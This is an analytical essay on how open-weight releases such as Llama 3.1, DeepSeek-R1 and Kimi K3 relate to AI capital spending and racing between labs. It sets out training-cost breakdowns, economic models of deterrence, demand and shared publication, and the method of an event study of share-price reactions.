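# AI capital spending after the Llama and DeepSeek-R1 releases: what it shows about racing

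## The open releases, the spending and what racing means

AI capital spending is the money companies put into the chips, servers, buildings and power equipment used to run artificial intelligence. It has risen steeply since 2024. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, together spent about $246 billion on long-lived assets in 2024, and they have told investors to expect $720–740 billion for 2026. Over the same period, Meta and then several Chinese companies published models close in ability to the best commercial ones and let anyone download them for free.

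In January 2025 many investors doubted that both trends could continue. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a free model, R1, and reported training costs of a few million dollars. If a strong model cost so little, American plans to buy chips by the hundred thousand looked excessive. *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox*, a Digitopoly column, distinguishes two related panics, one about the data centers that Microsoft, Google, Meta and others had announced, and one about the future sales of their suppliers, above all the chip designer Nvidia. Chip purchases did not fall. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) puts Nvidia's revenue at $44 billion for the quarter ending in April 2025 and $82 billion for the same quarter of 2026.

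Open competition may have calmed the contest to build stronger AI, intensified it or left it much as it was. The record is harder to interpret than it looks, because a company can spend a great deal without racing anybody.

### Models, training and capital expenditure

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes tokens, units of text about as long as a short word. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so others can download the model, modify it and run it on their own machines. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or licensed partners, and customers pay to send it requests. Companies often write "open source" when they mean open weights. The difference matters to researchers. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025)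 point out in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, for example, that DeepSeek withheld its training data.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This has traditionally taken most of the computing. Reinforcement learning comes later: the model attempts tasks, and training rewards success. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simple version. For each question in mathematics or programming the model writes 16 answers, and a program checks them, giving points for a correct result and for the required format. The trainers then compute, for each answer,

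advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation,

and adjust the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less so. An experimental model trained in this way, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition. Along the way it came to write much longer chains of working before each answer.

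Inference is running a trained model to answer requests. Every use costs money, and longer answers cost more, so models that write out pages of reasoning are expensive to serve. Reinforcement learning also involves a lot of inference. R1-Zero produced 512 answers at each of 10,400 training steps, more than five million in all.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years. The full cost of a server bought in 2026 counts toward that year's capex, but the company deducts the cost from its profits gradually over the server's life. Guidance is a company's published forecast of its own future spending or revenue. It reflects what managers intend at the time, and they can revise it.

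### The releases, July 2024 to July 2026

- 23 July 2024: Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) called it the "first frontier-level open source AI model" and reported training on more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The research group Epoch AI, on its page *Llama 3.1-405B*, ranks it second among the 67 models that it tracked at that date.
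- December 2024: DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose open-weight model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave the training cost that later alarmed investors.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, which it had made by adding reinforcement learning to V3. DeepSeek (2025) rated it "on par with OpenAI-o1", the closed reasoning model of the American developer OpenAI, and published it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it commercially.
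- 27 January 2025: technology shares fell, and Nvidia lost $592.7 billion of market value in a day, according to Dawn's *Chinese DeepSeek sparks global AI sell-off, Nvidia loses about $593bn of value* (2025).
- 5 April 2025: Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) also previewed a larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training.
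- 16 July 2026: the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, priced close to its closed competitors, and it published the weights on 27 July, as Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported.

The cost figure for V3 had been public for about a month when the shares fell. A model that is free to download also still costs money to run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running the model on 64 or more linked AI chips, far more than a private user could afford, so most customers have to buy inference from a provider that owns the chips.

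### What DeepSeek's cost figures cover

The most widely quoted figure in January 2025 was $5.576 million, the reported cost of training DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the total hours its chips ran by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, which US export rules allowed into China until October 2023. The company later published a further cost of $294,000 for R1, calculated in the same way.

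| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creation of training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

More than two thirds of the $294,000 went to R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner, and a small part to preparing examples, though accounts often assign all of it to R1's reinforcement learning. The table also leaves out a great deal of work. The V3 report's figure excludes earlier research and the trial runs that tested changes to the design, the data or the training method. The R1 figure omits preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on older chips.

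Neither sum includes the purchase of chips. Within days of the sell-off, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, cited reports in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the same generation, worth about $1 billion. He could not confirm the reports. That would be about 170 times the total in the table. V3's pretraining ran on 2,048 chips, about 4% of such a stock. Comparing $5.6 million with the capex of Microsoft or Meta therefore compares the rental cost of training one model with a company's total spending on chips and data centres.

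It is fairer to compare one training run with another, and on that basis DeepSeek's V3 did cost much less. Taboga quotes estimates from Stanford's AI Index of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B. The Llama figure is about thirty times the one for V3, but part of that gap comes from the hourly price of chips. Willison, a programmer who keeps a weblog on language models, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's count of 30.8 million chip-hours for the Llama model and 2.8 million for V3. At $2 an hour, the Llama run would have cost about $62 million, or eleven times as much as V3. That figure is also approximate, because the two companies used different chips.

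Amodei thought the saving was unremarkable. He estimated that the cost of training a model of given quality was already falling about fourfold a year, and V3 was weaker than American models that were 7 to 10 months older. It would therefore have been "on trend" for V3 to cost about an eighth as much as they did. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check the result closely, because the fourfold rate is his guess and he gave the cost of Anthropic's own model only as a few tens of millions of dollars.

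The prices were easier to verify, because both companies posted them. At launch, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. OpenAI listed o1 at $15 and $60, about 27 times as much. A request with 1,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would have cost about 2 cents with R1 and 62 cents with o1. R1 also cost less than a quarter as much as OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o, which was priced at $2.50 and $10. As Taboga observes, anyone with rented chips could serve R1's published weights, so the cost of renting those chips limited what any seller could charge, even if DeepSeek's low price reflected a decision to sell at a loss.

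### Racing as distinct from spending

A developer is racing when it builds stronger AI faster than it otherwise would because a rival might get there first. Writers on AI risk usually include the danger in the definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes race dynamics as intense pressure to put speed before careful safety testing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgments of 272 experts, describes developers or states rapidly building and deploying AI for strategic or economic advantage, with a growing risk that they release unsafe systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) stresses that fear that the winner will gain a decisive advantage can drive otherwise responsible people to cut corners.

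These accounts do not distinguish how fast stronger models arrive from how much caution developers give up for that speed. Commentary on the data-center boom often treats the amount of money spent as a measure of both. The three can change independently. A cloud company that buys chips to serve paying customers raises its capital spending without bringing a stronger model any closer. A better training method speeds up development on the same budget. A laboratory that shortens its safety tests to launch a week earlier may spend slightly less than planned.

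Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published a model in 2016 that makes the separation precise, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each firm has a capability *c*, which is how fast its talent and money would let it develop transformative AI if it took no precautions. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The firm with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its win ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A firm values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it minds losing.

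Suppose that the firms know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is also about what it can then expect to gain. By staying behind it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader is secure only while staying behind is at least as attractive, and the highest safety that meets this condition is

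*s* = Δ / *e* (or 1, where Δ is larger than *e*).

With *e* at 0.5, cutting the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the safety level it allows from 0.6 to 0.2 and doubles the chance of disaster from 40% to 80%. Spending affects the formula only through the firms' capabilities. If both firms spend more and gain equally, the lead and the risk don't change. An open release that lifts the runner-up shrinks the lead and raises the risk even if spending doesn't rise. The same release might also lower *e*, if coming second matters less once everyone has a strong model, and that would make the leader safer. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger.

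Other work also distinguishes how cautious developers are from the total resources they use. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a more fragmented industry puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they could develop safely or unsafely. Players who lagged chose the unsafe option more readily, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game is weak evidence about companies, but it does show that the incentive affects real people.

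There is less evidence about the companies themselves. OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, eleven days after R1, and a research tool called Deep Research two days after that. Mercer and colleagues mention a conjecture that DeepSeek would force OpenAI to rush its next release, but thought it too early to judge. Data centers take far longer than eleven days to plan and build, so this kind of haste would not show up in capex. It need not mean faster development either. When Anthropic released a stronger model within days of Kimi K3, some commentators speculated that American laboratories keep finished models in reserve, in which case the competitor would have changed little besides the launch date. Taboga found no public evidence that laboratories do this.

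Three claims about the open releases are in circulation:

- They calmed racing, because a lead earns less when a free model soon matches it, and laboratories and their investors then have less reason to hurry.
- They intensified racing, because they showed the leaders that rivals were close behind and gave those rivals a strong model to build on.
- They had little effect on spending, which rose for other reasons, such as demand from customers and plans that companies had made before the releases.

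One person can hold more than one of these views. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's costs were roughly what the trend predicted and that American companies would keep spending billions on training, which fits the claim that the releases had little effect. In a ChinaTalk interview, he said that the change was that there was a new competitor, and that several companies, probably including DeepSeek, would now spend much more on much more powerful models. This is closer to the claim that the releases intensified racing. The two remarks are compatible because the first is about the cost of a model and the second is about how many companies can build one, and rising capex is consistent with both.

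## What economic arguments predict when open models improve

A better open-weight model limits what closed labs can charge. It also makes AI cheaper to use and gives latecomers something to build on. If every developer published its work, none would have a lead to protect. These effects lead to different predictions about investment, and several of the forecasters work for companies with money at stake.

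### Deterrence: a free rival lowers the return on training

Imagine a single closed lab with identical customers. A model that costs *x* to train is worth *f*(*x*) dollars a day to each customer, and costlier models are worth more. Everybody can use the best open model, whose training cost was *x*, for nothing. The lab spent a larger sum, *y*, on its own model, so the most a customer will pay for it is the extra value,

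*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*).

Every improvement in the open model reduces this income, so a company that has not trained anything yet has less reason to start.

If a company that already has a model upgrades to a stronger one that costs *z*, it will earn *f*(*z*) − *f*(*x*) instead of the *f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*) it earns from its current model. The gain from upgrading is *f*(*z*) − *f*(*y*), which doesn't depend on the open model until that model overtakes the company's current one. The current model then earns nothing, so the gain becomes *f*(*z*) − *f*(*x*), and each further open release reduces it.

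Suppose the lab's current model is worth $10 a day to each customer and the planned one $14.

| Value of the best open model | Income from the current model | Income after upgrading | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | $10 | $4 |
| $8 | $2 | $6 | $4 |
| $12 | $0 | $2 | $2 |
| $14 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With a million customers and 200 days of sales, a gain of $4 per customer per day comes to $800 million, and a gain of $2 comes to $400 million. If the upgrade costs $700 million, the lab will build it when the open model is at $4 or $8, but not at $12. A newcomer gives up sooner because it has no current income to subtract. Its return is everything it would earn from the $14 model, which falls from $2 billion to $1.2 billion as the open model improves from $4 to $8. If building that model from scratch costs $1.5 billion, the newcomer will enter when the open model is at $4 but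 not at $8.

Expecting a better open model has the same effect as its release. Suppose the open model is worth $8 today, and everyone knows a version worth $12 will appear after 100 days. The upgrade then brings in $4 a day for 100 days and $2 a day for the next 100, or $600 million in all, so the lab cancels it. A credible announcement could therefore deter investment before the model is released.

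The example has only one closed lab. Two labs with equal models would undercut each other until the price approached zero, with or without an open model. Labs avoid this partly by specializing. If one company's model is clearly better at programming, the company has a small monopoly in that niche, and the formula applies there.

The example also leaves out the cost of inference. The technology analyst Ben Thompson stresses in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that this cost grows with a provider's sales, whether the model is open or closed. Including it makes the lab's profit per customer *f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*), plus the cost of running the open model, minus the cost of running its own. If the two models cost about the same to run, these costs cancel, and including them changes the argument little. If the open model is expensive to run, that protects the closed lab, and this may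 have been the case in July 2026. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs to ...* reports an average of $0.94 per task for Kimi K3, against $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

A harder objection is that the lab in the example cares only about profit, and a lab with some reluctance to build more powerful systems could behave quite differently. Suppose it would rather wait, but needs to earn $3 a day from each customer to pay its debts. With the open model at $4, the lab earns $6 and can afford to wait. At $8, it earns $2 and has to upgrade. At $12, even the new model would earn too little, and the lab gives up. Better open models would therefore first push this lab to upgrade and then stop it. This result depends on the $3 threshold. If the lab's reluctance instead reduced every gain by the same fraction, the open model would drop out of the calculation as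 before.

Falling expected profits may also take a long time to deter companies from training new models, because founders tend to be overconfident about their own success. In the meantime, they may train harder to stay ahead.

### Ball's claim about capital spending

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, applied the deterrence argument to capital spending. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, he wrote that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" and "deter further AI capex" (post copied in full by onusoz, 2026).

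Ball had described the mechanism a few weeks earlier, while complaining about government delays to new releases. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he says labs have only a few months after a release to make their accounting work before the model falls behind the frontier, competitors appear and margins shrink. He adds that the companies building data centers assume they can sell American AI services to practically the whole world.

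On this account, much depends on how far behind the open models are. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who used to build open models at the institute Ai2, thought the gap had narrowed from 6–9 months to 3–5 months, in an essay on Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3. If a lab earned all its profit during that lead, a cut from 7.5 months to 4, the midpoints of his ranges, would cost it nearly half the profit on each model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, was less impressed by Kimi K3 and guessed in *On Kimi K3* (2026) that it was about six months behind.

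Lambert agreed with Ball that strong open models would slow capital spending. They reduce the margins of closed labs, which leaves the labs with less profit to reinvest. They also lower investors' expectations of what the companies will be worth in the long run, which makes investors less willing to fund them. Lambert expected these effects to delay the most powerful systems, and he welcomed the delay because it would give people more time to deal with new capabilities. He did not think the effects were strong enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from ranking among the world's most valuable companies.

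Mowshowitz explained that Ball was referring to the capability of the largest frontier models, not how widely people use AI or how many chips they run. Many readers had taken Ball to be denying that open models spread AI faster. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it fits poorly with the word "capex", since companies also build data centers to serve customers. An open model could slow progress at the frontier while increasing chip purchases. In a later post, Ball complained that most of his critics did not know his earlier writing in favor of open models. He stood by that writing but thought the strongest models were nearing the point where they would be too dangerous to publish.

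The Decoder points out that Ball's criticism serves the interests of OpenAI, which sells access to closed models. Mowshowitz replies that Ball held similar views before he joined the company. Neither point shows whether Ball is right about investment.

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that investment can continue after a product becomes a commodity. The free operating system Linux copies many functions of Windows and macOS, and companies built Android and much of the cloud business on it. The profits moved to data, distribution and applications. Stout also sees a contradiction in Ball's position. If customers keep paying for the best models, free substitutes are little threat, and if they switch, they have decided that the best models are not worth the premium.

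The second half of that dilemma implies Ball's prediction, because labs that have lost their customers will have less to invest. Stout regards this as healthy competition, which is a judgment about the outcome's value. The Linux example is more useful for predicting who would keep spending. A company that sells computing gains when the software running on it is free, just as a printer maker gains from cheap ink made by others. Open models could therefore hurt OpenAI and help the cloud companies. Mowshowitz doubts that such companies would pay for frontier models at anything like the present scale if they had to give them away.

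### Demand: cheaper AI can require more computing

During the sell-off of January 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that more efficient AI would be good for the industry. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote on LinkedIn, as Fortune (2025) reported. He expected AI use to grow so much that it would become "a commodity we just can't get enough of".

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that better steam engines would make power cheaper, and that new uses for it could consume more coal than the engines saved. He was answering people who expected the engines to save fuel and postpone the exhaustion of Britain's mines. Digitopoly applies his reasoning to AI chips, and adds that total chip use could rise or fall. On that reading Nadella, whose company had spent tens of billions of dollars on data centers, was warning investors not to assume that chip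 sales would fall.

The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand: roughly, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Let *c* be the computing that one task needs and *r* the price of a unit of computing. If competition holds the price of a task down to its cost, that price is *p* = *rc*. With a constant elasticity ε, customers buy

number of tasks = *A* × *p*^(−ε),

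where *A* stands for the size of the market. An efficiency gain of *E* divides *c*, and therefore *p*, by *E*. The number of tasks grows by a factor of *E*^ε, while each task needs only 1/*E* as much computing. Total computing changes by

*E*^ε × 1/*E* = *E*^(ε−1).

If efficiency improves tenfold and the elasticity is 1.3, customers buy twenty times as many tasks and total computing doubles. With an elasticity of 0.7, they buy five times as many tasks and total computing halves. At exactly 1, total computing stays the same. Since the price of computing is fixed, spending on it changes in the same proportion. The number of tasks rises at least fivefold in all three cases, so growth in tasks or tokens can't by itself show that efficiency raised the demand for chips.

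A surge in demand may also raise the price of computing. If the supply of chips were fixed, the tenfold gain at an elasticity of 1.3 would raise the rent on existing chips by about 70%. The higher rent would later lead companies to build more.

Open models can also lower prices without any gain in efficiency, by forcing sellers to accept thinner margins. If the price of a task halves but the task still needs the same amount of computing, a demand elasticity of 0.7 means that customers buy 62% more tasks, which use 62% more computing. Computing use would rise at any elasticity above zero. Customers' total spending on AI would fall by about 19%, and sellers whose old price was twice their cost would have no margin left. Ball's and Nadella's predictions could therefore both come true, with labs earning less and chip makers selling more.

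The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) calls it questionable at best that demand for AI will grow as much in response to lower prices as the Jevons paradox requires. Its more serious objection is that the share prices of large technology companies reflected expectations of close to monopoly profits, which more competition would remove even if AI use grew.

In an essay written in the weeks after R1's release, Epoch AI expected spending to rise but warned against basing that forecast on the history of coal. Most studies of modern energy markets find that greater efficiency reduces total consumption, because the extra demand offsets only part of the saving. Better fuel economy, for example, has tended to make driving cheaper without increasing total fuel use. In water markets, however, greater efficiency has often increased consumption. Efficiency has no consistent effect across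 markets, so predicting its effect in AI requires data about AI.

Epoch AI prefers to ask how easily AI can replace other goods, including human labor, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If this elasticity exceeds 1, buyers devote a larger share of their total spending to AI when it gets cheaper, which the essay calls the substitution effect. For a product that takes only a small share of total spending, the elasticity is nearly equal to ε, so the formula above still applies. The essay also describes a performance effect: when a given amount of computing produces a better model, very large training runs become more attractive. Efficiency also lets more developers reach a given level of performance, which Epoch AI calls the access effect.

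The balance among these effects depends on the kind of improvement. Distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) mostly widens access. DeepSeek's design changes in V3 should also work in much larger models, so Epoch AI thinks they gave rich labs a reason to train on an even larger scale than planned.

Epoch AI's main evidence is that investment in computing for AI grew more than a thousandfold while the computing needed to reach a given level of pretraining performance fell about threefold a year. This refutes the claim that greater efficiency always reduces spending, but it does not show that efficiency caused the increase, because investors might have spent even more if progress had depended on chips alone.

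Cheaper computing has not always attracted more money. Computers' share of US output rose from a negligible level in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then fell after the dot-com crash. Epoch AI put it at about 0.6% in early 2025, although computing had kept getting cheaper. One explanation is that demand becomes saturated, since a second smartphone adds little for someone who can use only one at a time. Epoch AI expected AI to avoid this limit if it could do the work of people across much of the economy. Wages make up about 60% of US output, so spending on computing could in principle grow a hundredfold before it matched them. Epoch AI's essay would have predicted a decline if AI had stopped at chatbots.

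### Amodei on spending the savings

While Nadella was talking about customers buying more AI, Amodei, in January 2025, was talking about developers building better AI. He observed that performance rises smoothly with the cost of training. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. An innovation that doubles efficiency lets a developer reach 40% for $5 million or 60% for $50 million.

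Amodei argued that developers spend the savings from efficiency gains on smarter models, and that such gains usually lead companies to spend "more, not less" on training. He expected American and Chinese labs to use DeepSeek's methods to get better models from their planned training runs, while their budgets kept rising.

In his figures, each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so each doubling adds about six, however efficient the methods are. If every point is worth the same amount of money to a lab, a twofold gain in efficiency gives it about six extra points at its existing budget. It would still gain the same number of points from spending more, so its best budget doesn't change. The budget should rise only if later points are worth more than earlier ones, for example because a model that solves nearly every task can replace an employee while one that solves half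 cannot.

Amodei did believe something like that. He compared another tenfold increase in spending to the difference between an undergraduate and someone with a doctorate. He also wrote that labs would reinvest the savings in better models "for the same huge cost", as one would expect if every point had equal value. The essay thus claims both that efficiency does not reduce spending on training and that it increases it, and the first claim needs much less support than the second.

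Amodei named one limit on such spending, the money a company has, which open competition could reduce. A lab may want to put every saving into a larger model but be unable to raise the funds if investors have concluded, as Lambert expected, that it will earn less. Amodei's argument covers what a well-funded lab does with an efficiency gain, but not a rival's decision to give the result away.

### Catch-up: an open model brings in latecomers

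Other developers can learn from an open release what is possible and improve on the released system. This lets a company train a competing model more cheaply, but the company can also earn less from that model because the open one is free. Governments have less reason to care about the lost revenue, so open models could discourage racing between companies and encourage it between states.

A government that believes it is too far behind to compete in AI may sensibly spend its money on protecting itself against systems that others build. If a foreign company then publishes a model close to the frontier, and local researchers learn enough from it to produce something comparable, competing looks feasible and the government may decide to spend far more on AI.

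Governments may also face different payoffs from labs. The closed lab in the earlier example earns a little more for every small improvement, but a government might believe that the first country to lead all others by a certain margin will gain a decisive military or economic advantage. It would then pay nearly any price to reach that margin, even though it would gain almost nothing if it fell just short. An open model can give a country with no hope of reaching the margin a plausible chance, and it makes a leading country's margin harder to keep. Both effects could lead governments to spend more.

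However, fear of dependence need not lead to a race. Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* asks why any country would let a single American company or government control its access to so powerful a technology. A country that wants independence can download a model and run it on its own machines, which costs far less than building a frontier lab. Open models may therefore save money for states that only want to avoid being cut off, even though they give states that want to lead a reason to spend more on training. Outsiders can't tell from a state's data center budget which of these motives it has.

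A company that starts late can even compete without buying the chips itself. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days of announcing Kimi K3 because it lacked computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American (*China's open AI strategy is changing the race*) that publishing the weights would make available the capacity that other companies had built. The capital spending then appears in the accounts of hosting companies, many of which are not trying to build stronger models.

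Open models also have smaller effects in both directions. More engineers gain experience by working with them, and some will move to frontier labs. Published details of a model's design speed up everyone's research. But an open project may draw talented people into ordinary commercial work instead of frontier research. Mowshowitz thinks open releases have historically done a good deal to help others catch up.

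In January 2025 Amodei argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought large gains, which several companies could afford. He expected this to last only briefly, with fewer companies able to compete as the sums grew. But latecomers stayed competitive for longer than his argument implied. Lambert reports that eighteen months later Kimi K3 ranked third on the main index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, although Chinese labs had raised far less capital than American ones.

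A leader with a rival close behind may also accept more danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that advance a technology while running a growing risk of a disaster that would end all profits. They assume that a rival's progress never lowers, and may raise, a company's *proportional* gain from advancing further. The proportion matters because the company risks losing everything it already earns.

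The earlier example meets this condition as long as the open model stays behind the lab's own. With the open model at $4, the upgrade raises the lab's daily income per customer from $6 to $10. Ignoring the training cost, the lab would accept a risk of disaster of up to 40%, since a 60% chance of $10 equals a certain $6. With the open model at $8, the upgrade raises income from $2 to $6, and the lab would accept a risk of up to 67%. At $12, the lab has no income left to lose and would accept any risk short of certainty. As the open model improves, the dollar gain from the upgrade stays the same or falls. A better open model could therefore lead a lab to invest less but take greater risks with what it does invest.

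In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies can still stop in time if each sees immediately when the other has stopped. If detection is slow enough, racing until disaster can become self-enforcing. When a company strongly suspects that its rival will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each company prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping first. Open weights provide little of this information, because outsiders can't tell from a finished model whether the developer is training the next one.

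### A shared frontier: publication by everyone

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, analyzes what would happen if all the leading labs published their findings immediately. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their computing to devote to research on stronger models. Another 5% goes to safety, and the rest serves customers.

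Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a head start of one year multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5. Speed also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all of them, since safety researchers have less time to learn. The value of a month, *V*, is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces that accumulated risk. A lab slows down until

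*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the sensitivity of the prize to speed and π the prize's share of the industry's value. The discount rate appears *N* times because each lab counts only its own fraction of the danger that it adds for everyone. The other term is the gain from taking the prize away from rivals. With three labs, *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, a month of delay has to remove about 8.3% of accumulated risk before a lab accepts it. A common rule for all the labs, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, would require only *V* = *r*, or 0.25%.

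| | Research share of computing | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate labs, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures for racing labs are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the 50% research share and adjusted the contest until the labs would choose that share. The results for the common rule depend on those choices. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so coordination still helps but prevents a much smaller loss.

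If labs publish every discovery instantly, they slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Because each discovery reaches every lab at once, speed no longer improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. Each lab's research also moves the whole industry forward, so its own benefit from speed shrinks in the same proportion as its share of the danger. Each lab therefore weighs risk against delay as the industry as a whole would.

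Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short of this ideal. A developer that releases late keeps a head start until then. Labs that keep some research private still have a reason to hurry. Foreign rivals can also read whatever domestic labs publish, which is not part of the economic model. The releases of 2024 to 2026 were even further from the ideal, because the leading companies mostly kept their best models closed. A leader can use the findings a follower publishes while keeping its own private.

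In Gan's model, such a release may even speed up the takeoff. If it allows a fourth private lab to compete, the required value of a month rises from 8.3% to 10.6%. Research rises to 95% of computing, the most the model allows, and the takeoff period shortens to 14.6 months. With only two labs, the research share would be 11%. In these figures, the industry's total danger at a given research share is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs may do less research as their number grows, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. The prediction therefore depends on whether openness merges the labs' efforts or adds another competitor.

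Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. If audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs would respond by putting 75% of their computing into research, and the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be about 4%. The calculation does not measure how well the audits would work.

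The most important assumption for capital spending is that each lab's computing doubles every six months whatever the labs decide. The coordinated labs can finish in 69 months with a research share of 0.06% because they have nearly 3,000 times as much computing by then as at the start. In any month they own as many chips as the racing labs would and use almost all of them to serve customers, so the race could end without any change in capital spending. In Gan's model, the labs also earn nothing from those customers, so it cannot show whether lower profits would deter them or whether cheaper AI would increase demand.

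### What the arguments predict

Capital spending should rise if demand is elastic, if labs reinvest their savings, or if more countries join the contest. It could also grow quickly under deterrence, because that argument predicts only that spending will be lower than it would otherwise have been. The arguments differ more clearly in what they predict about how labs use their computing power and who enters the field.

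| Argument | Capital spending | Research share of computing | Funding for AI labs | New entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Lower than without open models | Lower once open models overtake closed ones | Harder to raise | Fewer closed labs |
| Demand from customers | Higher if ε is above 1, or if sellers cut margins | Lower, as inference grows | Depends on how much margin labs keep | More sellers of inference and applications |
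| Savings spent on smarter models | The same or higher | The same or higher | Higher, if investors expect stronger models to pay | Fewer at the frontier as costs rise |
| Catch-up | Higher, and in more countries | Higher | Higher, especially from states | More |
| Shared frontier, all labs publish at once | The same, by assumption | Much lower | No prediction | No prediction |

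## How share prices reacted to DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3

Economic arguments differ on who loses when a strong model becomes free. Closed labs should lose value if the main effect is on margins, and chip makers should if it is on the need for computing. Investors had to risk their own money on an answer within days of each release. But share prices move every day for many reasons, so working out how much of a fall came from a new model takes care.

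### How an event study works

An event study compares a share's return around a dated event with the return that its past behavior would lead one to expect. Li (2025), in *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch on the Value of Chinese AI*, applies the standard version to 152 Chinese companies. It has five steps:

1. Choose the event date, usually the first day on which investors could trade on the news.
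2. Choose the event window, the trading days over which to measure the reaction. A window of [0, +5] covers the event date and the next five trading days.
3. Estimate how the share usually moves with the market, using an earlier period. Li uses 120 trading days, ending 20 trading days before the release so that the event can't affect the estimate.
4. Calculate the share's expected return for each day of the event window.
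5. Subtract the expected return from the actual one. The difference is the abnormal return, and the sum over the window is the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR.

For a single day,

abnormal return = *R* − (α + β × *R*ₘ),

where *R* is the share's return and *R*ₘ the return of a market index. β measures how strongly the share usually responds to the market, and α is its usual return on a day when the market doesn't move.

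Suppose α is zero and β is 1.5.

| Day | Market | Share | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0% | +1.5% | +1.5% | 0.0% |
| +1 | −2.0% | −8.0% | −3.0% | −5.0% |
| +2 | +0.4% | +1.6% | +0.6% | +1.0% |
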